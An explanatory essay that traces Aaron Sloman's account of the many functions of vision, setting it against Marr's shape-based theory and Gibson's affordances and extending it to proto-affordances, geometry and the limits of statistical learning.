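# Aaron Sloman on what vision is for: affordances and the critique of David Marr

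## What David Marr and James Gibson said vision is for

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and artificial intelligence researcher, has asked since the 1970s what vision is for. His answer is that vision does many different jobs and connects directly with many other parts of the mind, and he contrasted it with those of two earlier theorists, David Marr and James Gibson.

Marr, a brain theorist who moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT in the 1970s, held that the main job of human vision is to work out the shapes and positions of things from images. Gibson, a psychologist at Cornell, held that animals see what their surroundings offer them, such as a place to stand, a thing to grasp or a drop to avoid. Marr also thought that seeing takes an enormous amount of computation, while Gibson rejected the idea that it involves computation at all.

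### Marr's three levels of explanation

David Marr's first success was a theory, published in 1969, that the cerebellum is a memory device for learning motor skills. He became dissatisfied with it because, even if it was right, it did not help anyone program a mechanical arm. He came to feel the same about the celebrated recordings from single neurons in the visual system. Physiologists had found cells that responded to hands, but nobody could use that knowledge to build a hand-detector or explain why a brain would need one. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the first chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr concluded that the field lacked an analysis of the task itself.

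Marr used a supermarket cash register to illustrate the top level of explanation, which he called computational theory and which covers what a machine does and why. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing (the rule for zero). The order in which goods reach the cashier should not affect the total (commutativity). Paying for two piles separately should come to the same total as paying for them together (associativity), and returning an item should cancel its price (inverses). Marr's point was that these conditions define addition, so the theory covers both what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute.

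The middle level covers how the register adds, which includes a way of writing the numbers and an algorithm that suits it, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. The register uses wires and transistors, but a child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm. The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr thought that trying to understand vision by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, without first learning some aerodynamics.

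Sloman's question belongs at Marr's top level, which covers why a system does what it does. Marr's general answer there was that vision has to derive properties of the world reliably from images of it. Much then depends on which properties these are and how the brain represents them. A representation, broadly, is whatever inside an animal or machine encodes information that it can use. Marr defined it more strictly as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. Every such system makes some information easy to get and other information harder. The numeral 37 shows a number's make-up in powers of ten, while the binary numeral 100101 shows the same number's make-up in powers of two. Powers of ten are therefore easy to spot in decimal and hard to spot in binary, and the reverse is true of powers of two. A theory of what vision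 represents thus also implies which information an animal can get quickly and which it has to work to recover.

### From an image to a mug

Marr proposed that the brain gets from an image to a description of an object through a series of representations, each of which makes the next one easier to compute.

The process starts with the image, an array of light intensities at the retina. Marr wrote it as I(x, y), one value for each point, and ignored colour for simplicity. Nothing in the array marks where the mug stops and the table begins.

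The visual system uses the image to compute the *primal sketch*, which makes explicit where the intensity changes and how those changes are arranged: edge segments, blobs, line endings, and groupings of these into longer boundaries. The sketch includes the mug's outline and rim, the borders of the stripe and the edge of the shadow, but only as changes in brightness. Even this is hard to compute. Early researchers in machine vision found that edges that matter a great deal in three dimensions often leave no clear trace in the intensities, while any textured surface produces many edge fragments that hardly matter.

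The next stage is the *2½-D sketch*, which records the orientation and rough distance of each visible patch of surface and marks where either changes abruptly. It shows the front of the mug curving away on both sides and a jump in depth between the mug's edge and the table behind. The painted stripe doesn't affect the geometry. The back of the mug is missing because the sketch covers only what the viewer can see from one position.

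The visual system builds this sketch from several kinds of evidence, including shading, texture, motion and the difference between the two eyes' views. Marr could cite a demonstration that the last of these is enough to recover depth, even without a familiar object. In 1960 Bela Julesz used a computer to fill a grid with random black and white squares. He copied the grid for the other eye, shifted a square region in the middle of the copy slightly to one side, and filled the gap with a new random pattern. Neither picture shows any shape by itself, but when a viewer looks at one with each eye, a square appears to float in front of the background.

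The 2½-D sketch is a poor basis for recognition, though, because it changes whenever the viewer moves. If someone leans over the table, the distances and orientations in the sketch change even though the mug hasn't. So the last stage, the *3-D model*, describes shape in coordinates attached to the object, using a hierarchy of axes with simple volumes fixed to them. It describes the mug roughly as a cylinder around an upright axis, with a smaller curved part joined to its side, and this description stays the same wherever the viewer is.

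### Why Marr put shape first

Marr traced his emphasis on shape to a lecture that the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington gave at MIT in October 1973. She described two groups of patients with damage to the parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain. Patients with right parietal damage could recognise a water pail seen from the side, and knew its purpose, material and weight. When they saw a pail from above, they did not recognise it and vehemently denied that it could be one. Patients with left parietal damage often had no language, so they could not name the pail or state its purpose, but they could convey that they had grasped its shape, even from an odd angle or in unusual lighting.

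Marr drew two conclusions. The brain must store the shape of an object separately from its use and purpose, and vision alone can deliver the shape, even when the viewer has no idea what the object is. The second conclusion contradicted the view of most computer vision researchers at the time, who believed that recognition needed every available kind of knowledge. A program by Tenenbaum and Barrow, for instance, picked out a telephone in a picture of an office partly by using the information that desks have telephones on them and that telephones are black. Marr agreed that people use such knowledge. He had once correctly identified a brown blob among his lettuces as a rabbit, although the visual evidence was plainly inadequate. But the patients showed him that people could often see shape without such knowledge.

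A larger study by Elizabeth Warrington and Angela Taylor (1978) supported the division. They tested 81 patients with damage to one side of the brain. The right-hemisphere group did badly at categorising objects by physical identity, and the left-hemisphere group did badly at categorising them by function. The data in a later paper, *Visual Object Recognition in Patients with Right-Hemisphere Lesions*, gave less support to the format of Marr's 3-D model, because they fitted recognition by distinctive features better than recognition by axes.

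Marr went further and decided that human vision is essentially about the shapes of things and their layout in space. He thought brightness, colour, texture and motion were secondary and could be added to a theory mainly about shape. Warrington's patients are good evidence that people can see shape without knowing what a thing is for, but they do not prove that shape is the main thing vision delivers. Still, the idea was a good starting point for a theory, because it gave researchers a definite output to aim at and a reason for each stage leading to it.

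### The housefly

Marr did not think that all seeing animals build 3-D models. He defined vision as a process that produces from images a description "useful to the viewer and not cluttered with irrelevant information", and he took usefulness to the viewer seriously. A pigeon uses its eyes to navigate and find food. One kind of jumping spider has a V-shaped retina and recognizes a mate by the red V on its back; a creature without the V may be prey. Marr thought it inconceivable that all these animals should use the same representations.

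His main example was the housefly, whose flight control Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio had analysed in detail. The fly steers with about five separate, rigid and very fast systems, which change its turning force only 21 milliseconds after a visual stimulus. One system controls landing. When the visual field expands fast enough because a surface is close, the fly heads for the centre of the expansion to land, turning upside down if the centre is overhead. When its feet touch the surface, the power to its wings cuts out.

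The fly uses another system to chase things. This system steers horizontally according to the angle ψ at which a target appears in the fly's visual field and the rate dψ/dt at which that angle changes. The steering equation has one term, D(ψ), that keeps the target centred, and another that multiplies dψ/dt by a nearly constant factor, r(ψ). The values in the equation evolved to suit chasing another fly a few inches away. If the target is an elephant a hundred yards away, the fly still sets off after it but never intercepts it.

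Marr guessed that the landing trigger, the detection of a small moving patch, and the patch's angle and speed make up about 60% of fly vision. He doubted that the fly represents surfaces. It uses measurements centred on itself, and as a result it sometimes chases a falling leaf. Converting such measurements into objective ones, such as an object's real size or speed, takes far more computation. Marr thought human vision does this, although it may also contain fly-like mechanisms for tasks such as following a moving target with the eyes. His theory of shape was about the more general part of human vision. A description of the mug that does not depend on the viewer's position or purpose can be used for drinking, packing or drawing.

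### Gibson: the information is already in the light

Gibson began with the light outside the eye. In his essay *A Theory of Direct Visual Perception*, which Noe and Thompson (2002) reprinted in *Vision and Mind*, he pointed out that daylight bounces between surfaces until it fills the air from every direction. Light therefore converges from all around on any point where an eye might be, and the surfaces facing that point give the light a structure. Gibson called this structured light the *optic array*. It consists of nested visual angles, such as the angle a wall takes up and the smaller angle of a window within it. The array exists whether or not an eye samples it, and Gibson thought this made it quite unlike a picture on the retina.

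Gibson distinguished the information in light from mere stimulation by light. Every year at Cornell, he and his colleagues repeated an experiment in which people wore diffusing eye caps, which can be made from halved ping-pong balls. Plenty of light gets through the caps, but it has no structure because it is the same in every direction. The wearers still sense light, but they see nothing.

Gibson used the term *invariants* for features of the optic array that stay constant as the observer moves. As someone walks round the mug, its outline in the array keeps changing, but certain ratios and relations do not, and Gibson held that these specify the mug's real shape. On this view the brain does not have to add depth to a flat retinal image, because perception does not start from that image. The animal moves its eyes, head and body, samples the array over time, and attends to the invariants.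 Learning can sharpen its attention, but the animal has no signals to decode and no need to mix memories with sensations. Gibson called perception direct in this sense, and he rejected the comparison between brain and computer outright.

Above all, the animal picks up *affordances* in this way. In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), Gibson coined the noun for what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. Each of these conditions is relative to the animal, so a pond can support a water bug but not a person. If the surface is also knee-high, it affords sitting, and knee height is lower for a child than for an adult. An object affords grasping if two opposite sides are closer together than the span of the hand, so a hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one.

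But an affordance does not depend on the observer's opinion or mood. A postbox affords posting a letter even to someone who has no letter to post. Gibson's boldest claim was that people normally see affordances first, and see separate qualities such as colour and form only if they have a reason to. So Gibson's viewer sees something to pick up, while Marr's works up to a cylinder with a handle. Researchers still argue about what affordances are and how they work, according to *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a blog post that rereads the chapter.

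Gibson's idea is most persuasive when an animal is about to hit something. As the animal approaches a surface, the surface's texture expands in the optic array, slowly at first and then very rapidly. Gibson held that this expansion, known as looming, specifies an imminent collision. An object of width S at distance Z takes up a visual angle θ of roughly S/Z. If the animal approaches it at a steady speed v, the angle grows at the rate Sv/Z². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives Z/v, which is the time left before impact. The animal does not need to know the object's size, its distance or its own speed, because the ratio is available in the changing light. A doorway expands too, but a new view opens up inside it, so the animal can use the light to tell a way through from an obstacle.

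Gibson also explained perceptual mistakes. A person who walks into a closed glass door has picked up the information for an opening, because the clean glass gave too little information to reveal a barrier. A bit of dirt on the glass would have prevented the accident.

### Marr's verdict on Gibson

Marr thought that Gibson had perhaps come nearer than anyone else to a computational theory of perception. He credited Gibson with turning the discussion away from sense-data, the private impressions that philosophers had argued over, and towards the senses as channels for perceiving the real world. He also thought Gibson had asked exactly the right question, which was how people get constant perceptions from continually changing sensations. Marr's discussion of Gibson covered invariants and surfaces but not affordances.

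Marr thought Gibson had not adequately explained how vision works. Gibson had written that the brain extracts invariants from the light and in some way "resonates" to them. For Marr, extracting an invariant was already information processing. The housefly illustrates this. It lands using the kind of expansion Gibson described, and Reichardt and Poggio could still write equations for how its visual system controls its flight. Where Gibson wrote that the optic array specifies the rigidity of a moving object, Marr replied: "Yes, to be sure, but how?" Gibson had suggested that detecting such things seems difficult only if one starts from the wrong assumptions. Marr, who had watched capable people at MIT struggle to get a computer to find the edges of a block, thought Gibson had vastly underrated the difficulty.

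## Sloman's theory: many uses of vision and many connections

Like Marr, Sloman tried to get a computer to see, and learned from this that seeing is very hard to explain. In the 1970s he and his colleagues at Sussex University wrote Popeye, a program named after the programming language POP-2, to find a word in a messy picture. In chapter 9 of *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, Sloman (1978) used the program to argue that even a simple act of recognition depends on combining several kinds of knowledge.

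### Finding a word among dots

Popeye's pictures were grids of black and white points. The black points formed capital letters made of straight bars, as if cut out of card, and the letters could overlap. The researchers could make a picture harder by adding stray dots or deleting some of the real ones. Sloman suggested looking at such a picture through a hole about 3 millimetres wide in a sheet of paper. Each patch seen through the hole could be part of many different things, but most people who look at the picture without the paper soon see a familiar word, often before they have recognised all its letters.

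The program described a picture at six levels:

- dots and the gaps between them
- line segments on a flat plane, with their junctions
- flat plates made of bars, which can overlap and hide one another
- the strokes that make up letters
- sequences of letters
- words

Each level has its own concepts, and patterns at one level represent things at the next. A bar is more than a set of dots, and a stroke can appear as a strip of card or as a line of ink. Sloman called the level of plates "two and a half dimensional", but unlike Marr's 2½-D sketch, it recorded only which plate was in front of which, with no distances or slants.

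One of the pictures showed the word EXIT. The program sampled patches of a picture until it found a few that clearly suggested lines. It compared these lines, kept the ones with the most support, and looked near them for weaker evidence. A pair of parallel lines suggested a bar, and a cluster of bars suggested a letter. Meanwhile, other processes gathered statistics about the whole picture, tracked junctions, and tried out bars as strokes.

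Because all this went on in parallel, the program could start on the letters before it had finished with the lines. Once it had found parts of an E, an X and a T, and signs that there were only about four letters, it could settle on EXIT and stop looking for the remaining strokes and the missing I.

Information could also flow downwards. If the unclear letter was an I, there should be an upright bar in that place, and the bar should have two long edges. The program could use this to decide which dots belonged together, or even that some dots were missing.

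The program sometimes chose the wrong word, and further processing then revealed the mistake. Sloman compared this to greeting someone in the street and realising a moment later that it was somebody else.

Other programs of the early 1970s also combined several levels of description, but typically only one part of the program was in control at a time. That part handed over control when it determined that it needed help, so it could continue an unproductive search forever if it failed to detect the problem. In Popeye, a result from one level could interrupt a process working on another, even if that process had not requested it.

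Popeye's world had no curves, movement or forces, and the program could not act in it. Sloman thought it would be very rash to treat Popeye as an explanation of human abilities. Someone who can read EXIT in the dots can also colour in the letters, cut copies out of cardboard, answer questions about the spaces between them, or see the dots as a road map. The chapter gives no error rates or timings. The group never published a full description of the program, but David Owen, who worked on it, published a paper on its intermediate descriptions in the proceedings of the 1980 AISB conference on artificial intelligence in Amsterdam.

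The project ended when a research grant application failed around 1978. Sloman attributed this partly to Marr's growing influence. Marr thought that artificial pictures had misled researchers into mixing top-down and bottom-up processing. Natural images contain far more information, and he argued that a system that used it would not need such elaborate interaction between levels.

Sloman replied that people understand cartoons and degraded pictures without effort, which also needs explaining. Natural images are also often poor, because of mist, dirty windows, leaves in the way or bad light. His reply does show that human vision can draw on knowledge when the image is inadequate, which Marr had already conceded in the case of the rabbit among his lettuces. It does not show that people need the same help to see a mug in daylight.

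### One output or many

Sloman later found a more serious fault in Popeye than its simple pictures. The program's many processes all served the single task of finding out what was in the picture. In notes he added to the online edition of his book in 2001, Sloman wrote that he had wrongly assumed that vision as a whole was like this, and that its main function was to describe the environment for other parts of the mind. He came to think that different parts of the mind use visual information at the same time for quite different purposes, such as keeping upright, planning a route, adjusting a grip and understanding other people. Some visual patterns also trigger a response directly, such as a blink.

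Gibson's idea of affordances helped Sloman make this change. In *On designing a visual system (Towards a Gibsonian computational model of vision)*, Sloman (1989) adopted the idea but kept a computational account of vision. He contrasted *modular* and *labyrinthine* visual systems. A modular system, the design he attributed to Marr, gives the rest of the mind a fixed range of descriptions of surfaces and shapes. A labyrinthine system has many kinds of output and many connections to other subsystems, and it can gain new ones by learning.

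The two designs differ in what vision can output. Suppose someone notices a mug about to slide off a tray. A modular visual system outputs the mug's shape and position, and other parts of the mind work out that it will fall and signal the hand to move. In a labyrinthine system, vision itself can detect the danger and signal the hand.

Sloman (2001), in *Evolvable Biologically Plausible Visual Architectures*, listed many things that vision does besides informing beliefs. It guides the hand as it picks something up and helps a person throw a ball into a bin. It can cause embarrassment, nausea or sexual arousal, and can change how someone hears speech.

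Many items on the list are compatible with a modular design. For example, a person could be embarrassed by a conclusion that another part of the mind drew from a description of shapes. Balance is harder to reconcile with that design. People unconsciously use the flow of the visual scene to stay upright, and a change in that flow can make them lose their balance. Describing the surfaces of the room first would take a lot of work that this task does not seem to need. Marr had allowed that human vision might contain some fast, fly-like mechanisms of this kind, so the disagreement is about how much of human vision works through such direct connections, and whether they are minor additions to a system for seeing shape.

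Learning is the other main difference. A beginner at the piano has to work out which line a note is on, remember the name of that line and then find the key, while a practised sight-reader plays straight from the page. In a labyrinthine system, practice can build a new route from the pattern of notes to the hands, and Sloman suggested that reading music uses its own learnt visual mechanism. Reading text is similar. Popeye's original word-finder worked rather like a spelling corrector, but Geoffrey Hinton, a member of the team, replaced it with a small neural network that researchers could train on a list of known words. The trained network would then suggest the most likely word for an incomplete string of letters.

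Fluent reading, however, is also consistent with a modular system, because practice might speed up only the later steps. To decide between the two explanations, we would need to know whether training changes the visual processing itself or only what happens after it.

A team can build and test a modular visual system separately from the rest of the mind, and every other part of the mind gets its information in the same form. But each of those parts then has to work out what it needs from that common description, which takes time, and it cannot recover anything the description leaves out. A labyrinthine system can give each part the information it needs, in a suitable form and at a suitable speed. However, it requires more mechanisms, duplicates some work and creates many more ways for the parts to interfere with one another. For instance, two parts may need the eyes to point in different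 directions at the same time. Sloman accepted that such conflicts would arise and said that researchers still had to design ways of preventing or resolving them.

### Three layers that need different information

The 2001 paper places vision within CogAff (short for "cognition and affect"), a general framework for whole minds. It divides the processing in a mind into three layers, which Sloman thought had evolved one after another. He considered this evolutionary story partly speculative and used it as a rough guide to design.

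The oldest layer is *reactive*. When it detects a certain state or event, it immediately triggers a response in the body or elsewhere in the mind. Insects may have only this layer. A simple reactive animal needs to detect things like edges, the slant of a surface and the flow of the scene as the animal moves. A more sophisticated one may also need to recognise food or a mate.

The *deliberative* layer can represent several possibilities, compare them and choose one before acting. This requires a long-term memory and a reusable temporary workspace. Some mammals seem to have such a layer, and perhaps some nest-building birds do too. Sloman expected this layer to be slow because it works through its options one step at a time. It needs visual information abstract enough to support predictions. His example was "if it sees me it will run". To use this prediction, an animal has to see which creature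 is which and whether that creature is looking its way, as well as shapes and distances.

Sloman called the newest layer *meta-management*. It monitors, evaluates and partly controls the rest of the mind. To do this it needs concepts of mental states, such as attention and fear, and Sloman suggested that the same concepts help people see these states in others. He also conjectured that people are conscious only of the small part of their visual information that this layer can access. On his account, one kind of blindsight, in which people respond to things they do not report seeing, occurs when damage affects this layer but the reactive layer keeps working.

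The three layers run at the same time, and none fully controls the others. For example, conscious effort cannot change a reflex, but months of practice can change how someone drives. Sloman added a fast alarm system that can interrupt any of the layers. It often makes mistakes because it reacts to patterns without reasoning about them. He also proposed a filter that protects slow deliberation from constant interruption, and used it to explain why soldiers in battle fail to notice some of their injuries.

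Several of Sloman's examples fit together in one scene. A parent talking to a friend in a cluttered room sees, through the open garden door, a toddler leaning over the edge of a fishpond.

The alarm system responds first. The child's posture, so close to water, is enough to make the parent break off the conversation and start moving. It may be a false alarm, since the child may only be crouching to look at a fish. As the parent sets off, the reactive layer uses the flow of the scene to keep the body balanced and place each foot. This requires continuous and very fast information, but it doesn't require recognizing that the thing by the pond is a child.

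The deliberative layer has a different task, which is to choose what to do. The way round the sofa is longer, but there are toys on the floor on the other side. A shout might make the child step back, or it might startle the child into the water. To choose, the parent has to see which gaps are wide enough to get through and, because the danger is to the child rather than the parent, how steady the child is and which way the child is facing.

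The meta-management layer may detect that the parent has been staring at the pond and that nobody is watching the step at the door. The parent can then deliberately look down. This is one of the conflicts Sloman had in mind, because the parent has to look in different directions to find a route and to watch the child. The layer's concept of attention also lets the parent see that the child is absorbed in the fish and has not noticed anyone coming.

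All of this information comes through one pair of eyes, and Sloman contrasted two ways it could reach the layers. In *peephole* perception, information enters through low-level senses and passes up from one central layer to the next. The top layer makes decisions, and instructions travel back down and out through the muscles. He called this an Omega architecture because the route is shaped roughly like the Greek letter Ω. In *multi-window* perception, the visual system has several levels, and each can supply a central layer directly. The parent can therefore keep their balance without first making a decision about the sofa, and the deliberative layer receives "the child is leaning over" without working it out from edges.

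Sloman preferred the multi-window arrangement for complex animals. He conjectured that such animals have several visual systems, which share the eyes, the optic nerves and some of the early processing in the brain. Gibson defined affordances relative to the whole animal, whereas for Sloman they are therefore also relative to the part of the mind that uses them. For example, the toys on the floor are obstacles for the system that places the feet and a reason to go the other way for the system that plans the route.

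### Requirements before designs

Sloman's method was to ask what a visual system has to do before asking how it does it. *Architectural and Representational Requirements for Seeing* starts with an analysis of familiar abilities. This analysis can suggest experiments on how an ability develops, which other species have it and how it varies with conditions. The results then limit what any proposed model has to explain.

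This is harder than it sounds, because people do not know all the things they use vision for, and what looks like one ability may be several. Sloman (2005), in *Evolvable, Biologically Plausible Visual Architectures*, an extended set of slides based on the 2001 paper, used the example of judging the width of a ditch, either to jump across it or to choose a plank to lay over it. The jump needs an estimate that can set the force of the legs, while the choice of plank needs one that the person can compare with a length of wood. Different parts of the mind may make the two judgements, and they may represent distance differently.

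Marr also wanted to analyse the task first. Sloman complained that Marr's three levels were only new names for requirements, design and implementation, which engineers already distinguished. The complaint is largely fair about terminology, but it is not an objection to Marr's method. Marr's top level covers what a computation is for, and his account of the cash register is a good analysis of requirements. The real dispute is over Marr's claim that human vision is for working out shape and spatial layout.

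The cash register has only one job, so analyzing it does not show how several jobs might share parts or interfere with each other. Sloman's architecture is meant to deal with that problem. He warned readers not to confuse his three layers, which are parts of a mind, with Marr's three levels, which are ways of explaining one.

Sloman's theory specifies requirements and is not a working system. The Popeye program ran, but it did only one of the jobs on his list. Nobody can test the layered architecture on a picture of a toddler and a pond, because Sloman did not provide the mechanisms to process the picture. He called the framework speculative and wrote that a huge amount of work remained, both in defining what each component does and in designing mechanisms to do it.

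The framework is also so flexible that it is hard to refute. It allows an animal to have one, two or three layers, and vision to have almost any output. If researchers discovered a new use of vision, they could add a connection, and if they found that an animal lacked some ability, they could remove a layer.

Sloman's general answer to this kind of objection came from his 1978 book, where he argued that explaining how something is possible is a central part of science, even when the explanation cannot be falsified. The philosopher Stephen Stich criticised that claim in a 1981 review, and Sloman was still defending it decades later. His answer justifies taking the framework seriously as a guide to what a theory of vision must cover, but it gives no reason to believe that human vision is organised this way. Whether it is depends on more specific claims that evidence could count against, such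 as the conjecture about blindsight.

Sloman looked to studies of brain damage, child development and differences between species for evidence. He suggested that an important early task was to combine such work with robotics and draw up a first list of the types of affordance that animals might use at different stages of their evolution or development.

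## Proto-affordances: seeing what could happen

A list of affordances could be almost endless, because animals can do so many things with so many objects. Sloman therefore proposed that affordances are made up of simpler parts, which he called *proto-affordances*. A proto-affordance is a possible change in a scene, or a constraint on change, whether or not it matters to anyone's actions or goals. Someone looking out of a train window can see that a gate could swing open and that a post would stop it, even if they have no use for the gate.

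### Possibilities in things

The idea of proto-affordances predates the term. In *Actual Possibilities*, Sloman (1996) began by observing that people intuitively grasp possibility, causation and constraint. They can see and think about possible shapes, pressures and motions, and about the constraints that link them. He suggested that Gibson's affordances, such as support and obstruction, might draw on the same intuitive grasp.

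Philosophers distinguish *de dicto* possibility, in which "possibly" applies to a whole sentence, as in "possibly, the gate is open", from *de re* possibility, which belongs to a thing, such as a gate that can swing. Sloman suggested that the ability to use knowledge about *de re* possibilities is the more primitive. This would suit a theory of animal vision, since animals such as crows don't have sentences.

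He also rejected a standard account of such claims, on which the gate could open if there is a complete possible world in which it is open. In *Natural Vision and Mathematics* (2016), Sloman objected that a child or an animal cannot think about the whole of this world, let alone a set of alternatives to it. He thought they grasp how the properties and relationships in a small part of the world can change, and which combinations are possible. He first proposed this in his 1962 doctoral thesis.

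Sloman (2008), in *Architectural and Representational Requirements for Seeing Processes, Proto-affordances and Affordances*, wrote that Gibson's theory needed extensions, including several ways of composing affordances from proto-affordances.

### An armchair and a doorway

An armchair and a doorway can serve as an illustration, although the example is not Sloman's. Seen from above, the chair is roughly a rectangle, 90 cm wide and 70 cm deep. The doorway is 75 cm wide, and nobody will lift or tilt the chair.

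Someone looking at the room can see several simple proto-affordances. The chair can slide forwards or sideways, and it can turn. The door frame will stop anything wider than the gap. All of this is true even if nobody wants to move the chair.

These possibilities combine. Facing forwards, the chair jams because its 90 cm width doesn't fit the gap. After a quarter turn, only its 70 cm depth has to fit, and it goes through. "Turn, then slide" is a compound proto-affordance in which one change makes another possible. To turn about its centre, the chair needs a clear circle about 114 cm across, which is the distance between its opposite corners (√(90² + 70²)). If a lamp stands inside that circle, someone has to move the lamp or slide the chair away from it first.

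People can see which way round the chair will go through the gap without measuring anything. They only need to know that the gap is wider than the chair is deep and narrower than the chair is wide, or 70 < 75 < 90. The chair's exact position in the room does not matter, and the same reasoning works for a toy chair and a doll's house door. Sloman suspected that researchers would make more progress by working on this sort of reasoning, which uses partial orderings of size, distance, slope and so on. An ordering is partial if it leaves some pairs uncompared; for example, someone moving the armchair does not need to know whether it is heavier than the sofa.

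Orderings have limits, though. If the chair were 74.8 cm deep, most people could not tell by eye whether it would fit and would have to measure or try it.

### Why not just see affordances?

A perceiver can use the same proto-affordance for different purposes. The chair's ability to turn is useful to someone who wants it out of the room, a risk to someone who has left a cup of tea on the floor beside it, and an opportunity for a child who wants to hide behind it. If vision delivered only finished affordances, a perceiver would have to learn each of these separately. A perceiver who sees that the chair can turn can work out what this means for each goal, including new ones.

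*Long Term Requirements for Cognitive Robotics* (Sloman, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) makes a related argument about grasping, using a dim, grainy photograph of a cup and saucer. Most people can pick out places to grip with a finger and thumb, and see roughly how the fingers would have to be angled. The angle changes smoothly around the rim of the cup and differs again on the handle and the edge of the saucer. If the fingers do not line up with the surface, the cup will twist when they squeeze it.

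The group argued that an animal could not learn to grasp by storing links between patterns of sensory signals and patterns of movement, because the number of possible surfaces and angles is astronomical. It would do better to represent the grasp itself, as two surfaces closing on something between them.

They suggested that this became useful when some animals evolved hands. An animal that grips with its mouth sees much the same pattern of visual change each time, because its eyes and mouth move together. Hands move independently of the eyes, so the same kind of grip can look different each time. A description in terms of surfaces covers all of these cases, as well as grips by the mouth, by two hands, or by somebody else.

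This is a good argument against a memory that stores every case separately, but a weaker one against a system that generalises from learnt grasps to similar ones, as neural networks do. Such a system might cope with an unfamiliar cup without representing the surfaces the way Sloman's group had in mind.

### Other individuals, and finding things out

If an animal can represent a grasp without representing whose grasp it is, it can also see what others could do. Sloman called these possibilities *vicarious affordances*. He and his colleagues pointed out that animals may need to improve the affordances of their young and obstruct those of their prey. A parent who moves an armchair away from an open window because a toddler could climb on the chair has seen a vicarious affordance.

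An *epistemic affordance* is information a perceiver can get in a situation, or could get after moving. Someone standing behind the armchair may not be able to see whether there is room for it in the hall. But they can see in advance that a step to the left would bring the hall into view and let them find out, even though it would do nothing to the chair.

### From furniture to geometry

A rod inside a square frame, again only an illustration, shows how close this kind of seeing can come to mathematical proof. The rod is thin, lies flat, and is longer than a side of the square but shorter than the diagonal, so it fits along either diagonal. Can it move from one diagonal to the other while staying flat inside the frame?

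It can't, because at some point the rod would have to be parallel to one of the sides, and it is too long to fit in that position. This reasoning depends only on the order of the three lengths, so it holds for every square and rod with that order. It also rules out the change between the two positions even though each position is possible.

Sloman collected many impossibilities that people seem to grasp without mathematical training. Two linked solid rings cannot be separated by moving them. Pulling both ends of a shoelace at once will not get it out of its holes twice as fast. In the 2016 paper he described a small theorem, found while writing it, about *polyflaps*, flat polygons with a single fold that he had proposed as toys for testing robots. A polyflap that touches its supports at only two points can tip either way about the line between them. To stay up, it needs a third point off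 that line, and its centre of gravity must be above the inside of the triangle that the points form. The supports can be at different heights, such as the tops of three unequal pillars. Someone who sees how the object could tip can work out what would stop it, without counting how often polyflaps fall over.

Sloman conjectured that the mathematical abilities behind the geometry in Euclid's *Elements* evolved from the perception of positive and negative affordances, which humans share with animals such as squirrels, crows and elephants. He thought humans added several layers of *metacognition*, the ability to examine their own thinking.

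He saw traces of this in childhood. Children learn some facts by experience and later see that those facts could not have been otherwise. He called these facts "toddler theorems" and gave examples in *Why (and how) did biological evolution produce mathematicians?*. Someone who walks round a house and then back the other way passes its features in reverse order. Pulling a string tied to a distant toy straightens the string before it moves the toy.

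Sloman's argument for the conjecture begins with Immanuel Kant, whose view of mathematics he had defended in his thesis. Kant held that the truths of geometry are necessary, do not rest on experience, and cannot be derived from definitions by logic alone. Sloman added in *Gaps Between Human and Artificial Mathematics* that David Hilbert published his axioms for Euclidean geometry only in 1899 and that modern logic is also recent, so the ancient geometers must have reasoned in some other way.

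His best example is the *neusis* construction, which Archimedes knew. With Euclid's compass and unmarked straight-edge, nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts. The task becomes easy if the straight-edge has two marks and is free to slide. Whoever found this had to think about what a moving, marked edge could do, because they could not have derived it from Euclid's axioms.

These cases show that people discovered necessary truths without a written system of logic, but their brains may still have used something like logic. People spoke grammatically long before anyone wrote a grammar. Sloman himself held that toddlers and many animals use rich internal languages that they cannot speak, so the lack of a public notation is poor evidence about what goes on inside a brain.

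The evolutionary part of the conjecture has less support. Sloman often cited Betty, a New Caledonian crow in Oxford that in 2002 bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. According to Sloman, videos show that Betty made hooks in several ways, all of which worked immediately, and he concluded that she clearly understood what was possible. He had been more cautious in *Understanding the Functions of Animal Vision* (2008), a set of slides in which he asked whether Betty knew why her method worked or merely used it. Her success is good evidence that she could anticipate what a hook would do, but not that she could see that some other shape was bound to fail, which is the ability that would link her thinking to Euclid's geometry.

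Sloman did not have a mechanism either. Around 1969, when he first learnt about AI, he set out to show how a "baby robot" could grow up to be a mathematician. In 2016 he wrote that nobody had yet done this, and that he was still trying to understand why it was so difficult.

### Can a system that learns probabilities grasp impossibility?

Sloman thought that much of AI was heading in the wrong direction. Vision researchers often use probabilities to deal with noise, poor resolution and hidden surfaces. In the 2008 slides, Sloman compared adding probabilities too soon to building a repair kit for an engine before designing the engine. A robot might estimate an 80% chance that the doorway is at least 70 cm wide. To use that estimate, it must already be able to represent the fact that the chair won't fit through a narrower gap.

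Sloman later made the stronger claim that statistics-based learning could not discover impossibilities or necessary truths, because "those are not degrees of probability". His example in the 2016 paper was putting a sweater on a child. It is hopeless to start by pushing the child's hand into the cuff end of a sleeve, and most adults can see why. A thousand failures would not prove that it is impossible, because they could not guarantee that the next attempt would fail.

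Sloman was right that impossibility is different from low probability. It is different even from zero probability. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, the probability that its tip will hit any particular point is zero, yet it always hits some point.

Young children seem to be sensitive to a similar difference. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson tested 335 children with a gumball machine filled with toys. AZPM's *Impossible, you say?* (2024) reported their finding that even toddlers can tell an improbable event from one that appears impossible, and are much more likely to remember the impossible one. This fits Sloman's view that the distinction appears early. But the children could also have been surprised because they judged the impossible event extremely improbable, so the result does not show that they grasped a necessity.

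The weak point in Sloman's claim is the inference from how a system learns to what it can do afterwards. Learning from examples may produce a system that carries out a procedure valid in every case. In Sloman's own account of evolution, natural selection is a "blind mathematician" that keeps what happens to work and understands nothing, yet it produced brains that can see why two linked rings cannot be separated. If selection can produce such brains, the fact that a network learnt from statistics does not rule out that it has the same ability.

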